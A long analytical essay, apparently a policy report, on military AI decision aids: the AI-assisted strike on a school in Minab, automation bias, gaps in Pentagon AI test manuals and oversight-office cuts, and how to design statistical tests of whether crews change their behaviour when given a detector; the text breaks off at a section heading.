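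The hours saved had been spent compiling the target list, and later stages of review remained. But compiling a list by hand involves looking at each item, and an officer who spends half a morning on a few targets may notice something odd about one of them. This incidental check is probably the easiest kind to lose, because no procedure mentions it.

### The school in Minab

An elementary school in the southern town of Minab was among the targets on the first day. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts differ somewhat.

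The error began with an outdated entry in the main US intelligence database, which still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, but commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the main database.

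The officials said planners fed the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. The officials thought these staff relied too much on the AI.

The staff apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that the information was sound. When a threat detector gives no alert, a launcher is less likely to be present. But if Maven did not check the age of its sources, the lack of a warning was no evidence that its information about the school was current.

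Palantir disputes that its software was to blame. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed a fault in Maven. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but added that staff who use such tools often develop their own understanding of what the tools do, which may differ from the contract. Software can therefore meet its contract while the people using it assume that it does more.

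Other causes had nothing to do with AI. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. By the formula, that reduction leaves one tenth of the time for each target. But commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning, and none of its members reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

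It is therefore hard to say how much difference Maven made. A staff working by hand from the same database would have started with the same wrong entry. They might have hit fewer targets on the first day and left the school for later, or somebody might have opened a recent satellite image and seen the football pitch. They might have struck the school anyway. The reports don't establish that Maven's speed led leaders to ask for so many targets. The leaders may have wanted an overwhelming assault in any case, although ordering a thousand strikes is easier when a tool can draw up the list in minutes.

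There is less dispute about whether a person made the final decision. Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a human made the final call in Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus was giving an opinion from outside the inquiry, but no published account contradicts it.

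In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission also saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that its report is not binding. The duty to verify applies whether or not staff use Maven.

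The Pentagon has not released its own report. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay its release until after the midterms. The Pentagon says the investigation continues. Until it publishes the report, the claim that staff relied too much on AI rests on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

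Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This should help, but staff will also have more reason to expect warnings, so they will need to know which kinds of error the function can't find.

### The case for speed and the case against it

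Commanders want speed because an enemy also makes decisions. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, explains this with the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a phrase from the Air Force colonel John Boyd. Whoever gets through the loop faster has an advantage, because the slower side is reacting to a situation that has already changed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a more practical reason. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, which adds delay without adding judgement.

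*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) gives the most concrete example. In May, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators about a system that sends aircrews intelligence on Iranian threats. People had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get such a report to a crew, partly because they had to convert top-secret material to a lower classification. With AI, it took two or three seconds. Conley said his command had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft over 60 days.

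He did not present the data at the hearing, and any count of aircraft saved depends on an estimate of how many would have been lost without the tool. But the claim is plausible, because a missile battery can move within 20 minutes and a late warning may be worse than no warning.

Critics focus on strikes. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) points to automation bias and warns that AI can produce more data than people can process, and that somebody may approve a partly false assessment in seconds. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The law does little to settle how much checking is enough. Lyngaas writes that it makes commanders responsible for their decisions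 but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

The critics' argument applies even if humans make every decision, as Hegseth says they do. If a commander approves 50 targets in an hour from summaries he has no time to question, the software has still largely determined the result. To find out whether this happens, one would have to know how often commanders reject a target and how often those rejections are right. The approval rate alone is not enough, because commanders could approve 100% of targets either because the list was excellent or because they did not read it.

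Conley's example and the Minab strike also differ in how much harm a delay would have done. A warning about a mobile missile battery loses its value within minutes, whereas the building in Minab was a fixed site that had visibly been a school for about eight years. Planners wanted to hit many targets at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was a reason to strike quickly but not to check quickly. Staff could have checked a fixed site weeks earlier, then checked it again on a recent image before launch.

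## What test rules require on human behaviour

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, which Palantir says was not its responsibility. An operational test with typical users could reveal such a misunderstanding if testers look for it. Pentagon rules require testers to evaluate how people and AI work together and how well a unit equipped with the system carries out its mission. But the department's manual on testing AI contains no instruction to measure how a crew's plans change once it has the system.

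The department's instructions and manuals set out what programmes have to do, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a briefing on AI testing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. A test team can therefore depart from a guidebook without breaking a rule. Departing from a manual is harder, and requires the DOT&E director's approval if the programme is on the oversight list, which names the programmes that DOT&E supervises from the Pentagon.

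Two US Department of Defense manuals, both dated 9 December 2024, matter most for crews. Manual 5000.101, the AI manual, covers operational tests of AI. Manual 5000.100, the strategy manual, covers test strategies, the high-level documents that set out what testers will test, how and with what resources. Both bind only the department's own organisations, so a gap in them does not show that JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, or NATO guidance has the same gap.

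### Which systems the AI manual covers

The Department of Defense wrote the AI manual mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as a threat detector trained on labelled radar signals. Clause 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward), generative AI such as language models, and "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to add these when their test procedures mature.

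Clause 1.1.b of the AI manual excludes generative AI because of how engineers built the model, regardless of how it affects users. Two planning tools could show an officer the same three routes on the same kind of screen. If one of them used a language model to write its plans, the manual would not apply to it, even though the officer would have the same reasons to accept the first route. Claude, which helped planners set priorities for the attack on Iran, is also generative AI. The manual isn't entirely consistent, because it requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as a fault in "generated content". That content comes mostly from the systems the clause excludes.

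The Department of Defense's strategy manual, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), applies to systems that the department buys through its acquisition system, with no exception for generative AI. A programme with a generative planner must therefore still write a test strategy and evaluate the mission. It is exempt only from the more specific duties in the AI manual, which include most of the detailed requirements about people.

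The department had still not removed the exclusion in July 2026, although US forces had by then used Claude in a war. That month, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list under the department's newer name, the Department of War, showed both manuals with their original date and no changes. The department was updating the list, since it included a new manual on developmental cyber tests from February 2026.

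### What testers must find out about people

The AI manual says testing "must include" the model's interaction with the human-machine team and with the whole system (clause 3.2.b(3)(a)), but it makes some tests of the model as a standalone component optional, saying testing "may include" them (clause 3.2.b(2)). These written rules give people more weight than Singh and Szajnfarber found in testing generally.

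Clause 3.3.a(3) lists eight matters under "human-machine integration". Testers must evaluate them and use the results in judging effectiveness and suitability. The table applies each to the helicopter squadron that began flying over the forest after receiving a detector.

| Clause 3.3.a(3) | What testers must evaluate | Bearing on the squadron's move to the forest |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The tasks of the system, "including the human", and what might prevent success | Relevant if the team counts choosing a route as a task |
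| (b) | Usability | None |
| (c) | Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time, and how much work the system can handle | None |
| (d) | How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected limits | Could reveal that pilots overrate the detector over trees |
| (e) | Confidence between the user and the system | Could reveal pilots' belief in the detector, but not their new route |
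| (f) | Whether users recognise unexpected system behaviour and react to it | Little, because the detector behaves as designed |
| (g) | Instructions and resources for users | Could reveal that the briefing left out the effect of trees |
| (h) | Effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming | Could reveal the added losses if crews plan their own flights |

Several of these items would give testers a clue about why the squadron changed its plans. Only (h) leads them to the result, and only if they let crews choose their route. Testers who assigned every crew to the open route could still claim to have evaluated teaming.

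"Workload" in item (c) means how much work the system can handle, not how hard the crew is working. The crew's workload appears in the strategy manual, where the Department of Defense lists it under suitability, along with usability, situation awareness, "capacity for responsible use" and trust. A strategy must include measures and methods for all of these, and separate measures of mission effectiveness.

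That list includes trust but not reliance. This matters because the trust ratings of the Army aviators in Ranes's study did not predict how much they used the automation. A squadron could report moderate trust in its detector, before and after, and still move half its flights. The list is open-ended, as is the one in the AI manual, so testers may add reliance or route choice, but they are not required to.

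The AI manual's shortest requirement on people, clause 4.1.a(7), may matter most in practice. It requires every test strategy to "include the human-machine teaming evaluation strategy". The Department of Defense does not specify a minimum number of crews, a baseline or a list of measures for it. Two clauses earlier, it names the metrics that a strategy must give for the model: accuracy, precision and recall. A programme could meet the teaming clause with a carefully designed comparison of whole missions, or try to meet it with a questionnaire.

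Early choices about what to include in the strategy are likely to shape later testing. The Department of Defense describes the strategy as an agreement between the programme manager and the people involved in testing, and commits itself to funding it. The strategy must also contain a table, the integrated decision support key, that matches each decision about the programme, such as whether to start full production, with the measures and test results it needs. If "share of flights over forest" is in that table, somebody has to collect the number before the decision; otherwise, a tester who wants to record routes will have to find the money and flight hours elsewhere.

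### A crew that changes while the model does not

In clause 3.2.b(3)(f) of its AI manual, the Department of Defense requires testers to characterise emergent behaviour "as the AI-enabled or autonomous DoD system learns and changes its behavior" in response to input data. The manual's glossary attributes emergence to interactions between simple components "within a complex AI system". Read literally, both passages are about software. If a detector did not change, the clause would give testers little to do, even if the squadron using it changed its habits every month.

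A test team could argue for a wider reading. Under clause 3.3.a(3)(a), the human is part of the system, so a system that includes a crew learns when the crew learns. The working group that plans a programme's tests must also document "unexpected or emergent behavior" of the system under test, and that clause contains nothing about learning. Clause 4.3.b(2) is broader still, requiring testers to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment whatever their cause. If a squadron started taking a route its commanders used to rule out, and the commanders were surprised, that would surely qualify.

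The wider reading is reasonable but would be hard to enforce. "Input data" is an odd way to describe what a pilot learns from other crews' stories, and the glossary doesn't mention people. A duty to document the unexpected also applies only after somebody notices something. If all the crews in a trial have the detector and nobody recorded where they flew before, 60% over forest may not look unexpected. A programme manager short of money could also cite the glossary and refuse to pay for flights whose only purpose is to study the crew.

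Another clause requires testers to define the "operational space", the range of conditions in which forces will use the system, and to collect evidence across all of it. For the squadron, that should include flights over forest as well as open country. But no clause requires testers to find out how often crews choose each route, so they could measure both loss rates correctly and still predict an overall loss of 2.7% instead of 6.2%.

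The manual's examples of an adequate test also leave out operator behaviour. Testers must define criteria for adequacy, and the two examples given are how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. These are sensible checks on a model, but a dataset of recorded signals can match the forest perfectly and contain no information about whether a crew with the detector will go there.

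The test rules do not explicitly require anyone to measure changed behaviour across a mission. They do require testers to measure mission results with operational users, and changed behaviour will affect those results if crews are free to change what they do. Whether testers can separate the effects of a better detector from those of a bolder crew depends on how they design the comparison.

### Advice that goes further than the rules

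The April 2024 guidance framework from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office recommends free-play tests, which are closer to what the squadron would need. The AI manual, which came eight months later, does not require them.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers also treats emergence more broadly than the manual, because it counts the user as part of the system. It advises engineers running early, controlled trials to look for changes in the crew. Oddly, the binding manual for later, more realistic trials defines emergence in a way that excludes the crew. The guidebook's advice is worth following, although crews have little room to change their plans in a scripted early trial.

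The Department of Defense (2025) concedes in its September guidebook on autonomous systems that measures for teaming are still immature. This may be why the manual demands a teaming evaluation strategy without describing one. Even without a standard test, officials could have required programmes to log what crews planned and did, because that needs no theory of teaming.

Pressure to involve users more has also come from outside the department. In December 2025, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the department revise its test policies to require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies, iterative testing and continuing input from end users. The department agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Continuing input would help designers, but it doesn't measure behaviour. A pilot may tell them at every meeting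 that the display is cluttered and never mention that he now flies over the forest, because he considers that a decision about the mission, unrelated to the display.

### The office that reviews the strategies

Clause 4.1.a(7) is so short that the people who review test strategies largely decide what it means. DOT&E reviews the strategies for programmes on the oversight list. A reviewer who knows the research on automation could send back a strategy that relied on a questionnaire, but one with too many programmes and no background in the subject might approve it.

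An order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 27 May 2025 cut DOT&E from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, removed all but one of its senior executive posts and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of posts had risen to 45 by September 2025. Many of the original 126 posts were vacant before the order, when 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

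Hegseth's stated reason was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services also have their own test teams, so ending a central review does not end testing. In a November 2025 speech about buying weapons, Hegseth made the wider argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Presumably he meant that troops are in more danger without a weapon than with one that has a few faults.

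That may be true of a missile that forces badly need, but it is less convincing for a decision aid whose main fault could be its effect on crews' choices. The squadron's detector worked on both routes and still raised losses. Fielding it sooner, without finding out how crews would use it, would therefore have increased the operational risk that Hegseth wants to reduce.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". GAO's auditors found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staff told the auditors that each of them now covered more programmes, often outside their own fields. The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.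 Military Times points out that they found a greater risk but did not identify a fielded system with a fault that the smaller office had missed.

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for years. The cuts explain at most part of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Limited coverage of quick purchases is a clearer and older weakness. The middle tier of acquisition lets the services skip some of the usual steps to field equipment faster. In February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of about 110 active efforts of this kind, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests that the law requires. If a service bought a planning tool this way, DOT&E might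 never read the teaming strategy the service wrote for it.

Congress could change that. In its letter to the committees in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asks whether lawmakers need to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing to do what Congress expects. GAO made no formal recommendations.

The reorganisation also removed the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The directorate's deputy director and other DOT&E officials had sponsored research on how to test AI and systems that keep changing, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). DOT&E gained new units for cyber and space. It is still responsible for the AI manual and will have to decide when generative AI is ready to come under it, with fewer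 staff who have worked on the question.

DOT&E's future size was still undecided in mid-2026. Congress had given the office 60 days after the 2026 appropriations law passed to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office had not submitted the report by May. In June, according to GAO, it was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

During the summer it also removed its annual reports from public view. Readers now need a department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is a real concern, because a program can combine hundreds of minor findings faster than an analyst can. But some of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries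 have had ample time to copy them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the department to explain the decision by 26 August, arguing that publication helps ensure the military fixes serious faults. Outside researchers have also lost one of the few places where they could check whether testers had studied how crews used a system.

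## Designing a comparison that can show a change in behaviour

The Pentagon requires testers to measure mission results but leaves them to design the comparison. To show whether a detector changed where crews wanted to fly, the test team needs some crews to fly without it, and missions that let crews choose where to go.

*Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Research Council, 1998) examined test plans for several military systems, including a missile warning system, and found no evidence of a methodical approach to planning. DOT&E now wants a test design to state its goals, a mission-focused measure for each goal, the factors that testers will vary, and how the planned analysis supports calculations of statistical power (the chance of detecting a change of a given size). For a decision aid, the measures should include what crews choose to do.

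### Predicting the change

The team can begin by giving a few pilots a map, an ordinary pick-up mission and a description of the detector, and asking how they would plan the flight with and without it. They might say they would cut across the forest, fly higher or leave the door observer behind. An officer from headquarters might say he would order pick-ups he now refuses. People don't always know what they will do, so these answers are guesses, but they help the team decide what to record.

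The test plan should give each guess a direction and the size of change that would matter. In the route example, crews flew over the forest in 10% of flights before they had the detector, and a share above about 37% would cancel its benefit. The team should also name its main measure in advance. If it records 20 unrelated kinds of behaviour and none has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed at the usual 5% significance level. The team should report any unexpected change and check it with new data.

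The National Research Council also recommends small preliminary tests under realistic conditions. Running two or three crews through a simulator for a day could show whether the missions offer a real choice of route. If the deadline is so tight that crews can meet it only by taking the forest route, every crew will take that route, with or without a detector.

### A baseline with both routes open

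DOT&E's *Baseline Evaluation* advises testers comparing a new system with the old one to try to keep the mission, enemy, terrain, friendly forces and available time the same. In one example, a team flying the new Block III Apache helicopter completed a mission at high altitude in hot, windy conditions with power to spare, while a team flying the older version could not complete it.

That comparison worked because more power helps on the same mission whatever the crew thinks of it. When testers compare crews with and without a detector, both groups should fly in the same area against the same launchers, but testers shouldn't assign them the same route, because that would remove the choice they want to study.

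Crews in the baseline group should have whatever the squadron uses now, including the door observer. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Baseline Methodology Guide* takes a similarly broad view of a baseline, focusing on how controllers and air traffic control systems work together.

### The four cells

The comparison has four groups of missions, called cells, because a crew either has the detector or doesn't, and either must fly the old plan or may make its own. The table shows the loss rate in each cell, using the invented numbers from the route example and assuming that crews without the detector keep their old habits when they make their own plans.

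| | Old plan imposed | Crew plans freely |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Detector | 2.7% | 6.2% |

The fixed-plan effect is the difference between the two left cells, 2.7 − 4.6 = −1.9 percentage points. The plan-change effect is the difference between the two bottom cells, 6.2 − 2.7 = +3.5 points. The total change is their sum, +1.6 points.

Testers impose the old plan by assigning routes in the old proportions, with one flight in ten over the forest, and by setting the height and departure time. Pilots must still be free to turn away after an alarm and then rejoin the route. Otherwise the detector could not help them, and the fixed-plan effect would be close to zero however good the detector was.

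The comparison needs the top right cell, even though it seems to repeat the one beside it, because crews may be bolder in a test, where nobody dies, than in a war. Suppose crews without the detector fly over the forest in 20% of free missions instead of 10%. Their loss rate is then 5.2%, so the detector raises losses by 1.0 point, not 1.6. Of the 3.5-point difference in the bottom row, about 0.7 comes from crews being bolder in any test, and 2.8 from the detector's influence on their plans. Without the top right cell, the team would attribute the whole difference to the detector.

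### Which plan to impose

Statisticians call the plan in this design a mediator because the treatment changes it and it in turn changes the outcome. The effect of a treatment with the mediator held at one value is a controlled direct effect. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that this effect depends on the value chosen. The detector lowers losses by 1.9 points if testers impose the old plan, but by 1.0 point if they send every flight over the forest, where it works poorly. Testers who report a fixed-plan effect also need to report which plan they fixed.

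*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* also points out that there is no such thing as a controlled indirect effect. If testers invent a plan that no crew would have flown, they can subtract one cell's result from the other's, but the difference doesn't measure how much of the detector's effect came from changing crews' plans.

The subtraction makes sense if the imposed plan is the one each crew would have flown without the detector. The two parts are then what statisticians call natural direct and indirect effects, which add up to the total effect (*Challenges in Statistics*, 2025).

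Even then, the order of the steps affects how much of the total change each step accounts for. If the squadron first moved 60% of its flights to the forest without a detector, losses would rise by 3.0 points, to 7.6%. The detector would then lower them by 1.4 points, to 6.2%. The total is still a rise of 1.6 points. Starting from the old plan makes more sense for most test teams because the squadron uses that plan now.

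Evaluators can have each crew plan the mission without the detector, then randomly assign the crews to three groups. The first group flies its plan without the detector, the second flies its plan with the detector, and the third gets the detector and may plan again. But people tend to stay close to a plan they have already made. Crews that plan twice may therefore move to the forest less often than crews that had the detector from the start, so the test would underestimate the shift.

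Imposing a plan can also change what crews think of the detector. A pilot ordered to stay over open country may conclude that the testers don't trust it over trees. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes the same problem in surveys. Its design gives some respondents both a race and a party, and others only the race. The main threat to the comparison is that stating the party changes how respondents view race. In the squadron's test, the briefing can at least describe the detector the same way to every group and explain that a random draw decided who plans freely.

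### What stays mixed together

A detector can change how a crew behaves without changing its route. If the pilot spends less time looking out of the window, the crew may miss launchers that the detector also misses. The fixed-plan effect includes this loss, so the −1.9 points could consist of −2.4 from useful warnings and +0.5 from poorer lookout. The team can't separate the two by subtracting between the four cells, so it would need a record of where pilots look, or missions in which the detector fails.

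The plan-change effect also covers several changes at once. A crew that moves to the forest may fly lower and leave later too, and the four cells measure only the combined result. If height matters, testers can add a cell in which crews choose their height but not their route.

Headquarters can change its behaviour too, but in a test, the testers usually decide how many missions each crew flies. If commanders would respond to the detector by ordering twice as many pick-ups, the test will show this only if someone from the squadron's headquarters takes part and is free to give those orders.

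### Letting crews ignore the detector

Crews with the detector should be free to switch it off, turn down the sound or disregard it. Squadrons will do these things in service if false alarms annoy them, so a test that forbids these actions measures a way of working that may not last a month. In Ranes's study, Army aviators could choose when to use automation. Without that choice, the researchers could not have learned that the aviators used the poorer version about as much as the better one.

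This freedom makes the analysis harder, because crews that use the detector may differ from those that don't. Suppose two of six crews switch it off after a day of false alarms and stay over open country, while the other four fly over the forest in 90% of their missions. Across all six crews, 60% of missions are over the forest. An analyst who dropped the two crews for not using the system would report 90% and predict a loss rate of 8.3% instead of 6.2%.

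The main comparison should therefore count every crew in the group the draw assigned it to, whether or not the crew used the detector. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates the effect of giving a squadron the detector, which is the decision the buyer faces. Analysts can look separately at the crews that used it, but those crews selected themselves.

### Several levels of capability

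A test that compares one version of the detector with no detector shows crews' behaviour at only two levels of capability, and the developer will probably release a new version within a year. By testing several levels, testers can see whether crews' plans change with the detector's actual performance.

Suppose crews with a detector fly over the forest 60% of the time, however good the detector is. With the current version, the loss rate over the forest is 9% and overall loss is 6.2%. If an improved version cut the forest rate to about 6.3%, overall loss would return to 4.6%, the same as without any detector. At a forest rate of 3%, overall loss would be 2.6%, and the bold plan that is harmful with the current version would be sensible. But if crews become bolder with each improvement, for example by flying nearer to known launchers, losses may not fall this way.

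A better detector may also change what operators pay attention to, which a test of only one version can't show. In Yeh's experiments, people noticed more unexpected targets when cues were only partly reliable. The National Research Council notes that performance often changes steeply over part of a factor's range and hardly at all elsewhere, so testers should run more trials where it varies most.

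Testers can simulate a weaker version of the decision-support system by delaying or omitting some warnings. They can simulate a version stronger than any yet built by giving the software the true positions of most launchers. Each crew should use only one version, because a crew that has just flown with the best one may expect the next to perform as well.

### What a simulation can narrow down

Terrain, time pressure and the number of launchers may also matter. With the four cells, three levels of terrain, two deadlines and two levels of threat, the test would have 48 combinations, far too many for a dozen crews.

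The National Research Council explains that testers can run fewer trials if they assume that factors don't interact, meaning that each factor has the same effect whatever the levels of the others. With three factors at two levels each, one trial of each of the eight combinations then gives estimates as precise as two trials of each would without that assumption. However, the plan-change effect depends on an interaction, because the detector changes losses by a different amount when crews may plan freely. Testers can reasonably assume that some other factors, such as the deadline and the weather, don't interact, but they have to keep this interaction in the analysis.

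A simulation can help decide which conditions to keep. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated an unmanned vehicle crossing a road network with hidden bombs while a drone scanned the road ahead. Either a simulated human or a simulated AI judged whether a road was clear and chose where to go next. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more with the terrain. The researchers varied map size, terrain, bomb density and the confidence of both human and AI, and measured travel time, path length, classification errors and bombs hit.

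One study compared an AI working alone and a human working alone with several arrangements that used both. In one arrangement, the human had to approve the AI's classifications. The human required less confidence from the AI after each correct classification, but 20% more after the vehicle encountered a bomb. In another arrangement, the AI monitored the human and stepped in only if it disagreed and was clearly more confident than the human.

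Some arrangements scored outside the range between AI alone and human alone, and their relative performance depended on the environment. Changing only the human's part made a significant difference, even when technical performance stayed the same. The main results are in charts without exact figures, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

An undated presentation on a smaller version, *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, does give numbers. AI alone took 75.6 minutes on average and hit 0.26 mines per run. Humans alone took 212 minutes and hit none. When a human approved the AI's work or sent it for human analysis, the combination took 101.8 minutes and also hit none. That is about half the time humans took alone, but another slide lists 137 minutes for humans alone, in which case the combination took only about a quarter less time.

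The simulated human follows rules the researchers wrote, so if those rules contain nothing about crews becoming bolder, no number of runs will show it. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, therefore presents such simulations as a way to choose which arrangements to test with people. It also found that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust, which is a reason to test for trust explicitly. The squadron's testers could run thousands of simulated flights with different forest shares, find the conditions in which the share makes the most difference to losses, and test real crews only in those.

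### Who flies, and in what order

The crews should come from ordinary squadrons, with a typical mix of new and experienced pilots.

With only a few crews, assigning them to groups at random can easily put most of the best ones in the same group. The National Research Council suggests using a pretest to balance the groups. The team could have 12 crews fly a few missions without the detector and rank them by how often they choose the forest. It could then pair neighbours in the ranking and toss a coin to decide which crew in each pair joins which group.

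Another option is a crossover design, in which each crew flies both with and without the system. A crew's lasting strengths and weaknesses then affect both sides of that comparison and largely cancel out. Ruth Thornton used this design to study how automation affects crew coordination. Each of her 24 two-person crews flew both with and without an autopilot, but in only one kind of weather, either wind and turbulence or calm conditions.

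The order in which crews fly with and without the detector can affect the results, because crews learn the terrain as they go and also get tired. If every crew flies with the detector second, as the battle managers did with their new software in the Air Force's first sprint, improvement from practice will look like an effect of the detector. If half the crews start with the detector and half start without it, ordinary learning should affect both conditions about equally.

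It doesn't account for habits that remain after crews stop using the detector. Suppose crews choose the forest 10% of the time if they start without the detector, but 40% of the time if they have just given it back. The average without the detector is then 25%. If crews choose the forest 60% of the time with it, the shift appears to be 35 points when it is really 50.

For a detector, it is safer to have all crews fly without it first. Half of them, chosen at random, then get the detector, while the rest continue without it. Any change in the crews without it comes from practice, tiredness or familiarity with the test. No crew has to unlearn the detector, and the early missions also serve as the pretest.

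Both groups need the same amount of training on their equipment, and crews with the detector need enough practice to use the display easily. To see whether the test has lasted long enough, the team can plot the forest share against the mission number. If the share is still rising in the last few missions, the test ended before the crews' behaviour had settled, and the team should extend it or bring the same crews back some months later.

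### How many missions the test needs

The obvious measure is the loss rate, and the team would want to know whether it had really gone from 4.6% to 6.2%. By convention, testers often accept a 5% chance of announcing a change when there is none (in either direction) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent missions needed in each group is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

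Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the normal curve and the two chosen error rates. For rates of 4.6% and 6.2%, n is about 3,100 sorties per group, with about 143 expected losses in one group and about 192 in the other. At 20 sorties a day, flying both groups would take ten months, and few squadrons could spare the aircraft.

A change in route choice is much easier to detect. For a shift in the forest share from 10% to 60%, the same formula gives 11 missions per group. The formula's approximation is poor with so few missions. Fisher's exact test doesn't rely on it and needs 17 per group, which is still less than 1% of 3,100.

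Detecting a shift from 10% to 20% would take about 200 missions per group. But the squadron cares most about a share above 37%, and detecting a shift from 10% to 37% would take about 35 missions per group.

These numbers hold only if the missions are independent, and repeated flights by the same crew are not. A bold crew that chooses the forest on one mission will probably choose it again on the next. The team therefore has to divide the number of missions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of missions per crew and the correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between crews. If 12 crews fly eight missions each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. For a comparison between crews, the 96 missions then provide only as much information as 40 independent ones.

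Extra missions by the same crews add little information. If the 12 crews flew 24 missions each instead of eight, the total would rise from 96 to 288, but the equivalent number of independent missions would rise only from 40 to 51. Spreading the original 96 missions over 24 crews, with four each, would raise it to 60. Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between missions flown by the same crew, before the test, so the preliminary trials should produce a rough estimate.

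The penalty applies differently in a crossover design, where each crew is compared with itself. If crews differ only in boldness and all respond to the detector alike, 96 missions count for about 120. But crews probably respond differently, in which case the number of crews again limits the result.

To estimate whether the detector leads to more deaths, the team needs loss rates as well as route choices, which it can combine using the loss formula from the route example. The test crews' choices give the share of flights on each route. The loss rates can come from simulations, range trials and earlier tests, which produce far more flights.

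Suppose six crews with the detector fly eight missions each and choose the forest in 60% of them. With the same ρ, their 48 missions carry about as much information as 20 independent missions, so the true share could plausibly be between about 38% and 82%. If the loss rates are 2% over open country and 9% over the forest, overall loss is between 4.7% and 7.7%. Even the low end is slightly above the original 4.6%. If the 9% comes from only 1,000 simulated flights, it is uncertain by 1.8 points either way, and the range for overall loss widens to between 4.4% and 8.0%. With 10,000 flights, the range narrows again to about 4.7% to 7.7%.

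More simulated flights can't correct a simulation that is wrong about missiles or trees. The calculation also assumes that the loss rate on a route is the same for crews that chose it and crews that testers sent there. Crews that choose the forest may be better than others at flying low, or more careless. Testers could roughly estimate the difference by sending a few randomly chosen crews over the forest and comparing their loss rate with that of the crews that chose it.

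Testers can also learn more from each flight by measuring something continuous, such as the number of seconds a helicopter spends within range of a launcher, rather than whether it was shot down or got through. The National Research Council notes that a continuous measure, such as the distance by which a missile missed, generally carries more information than a hit or a miss.

### The cheapest acceptable design

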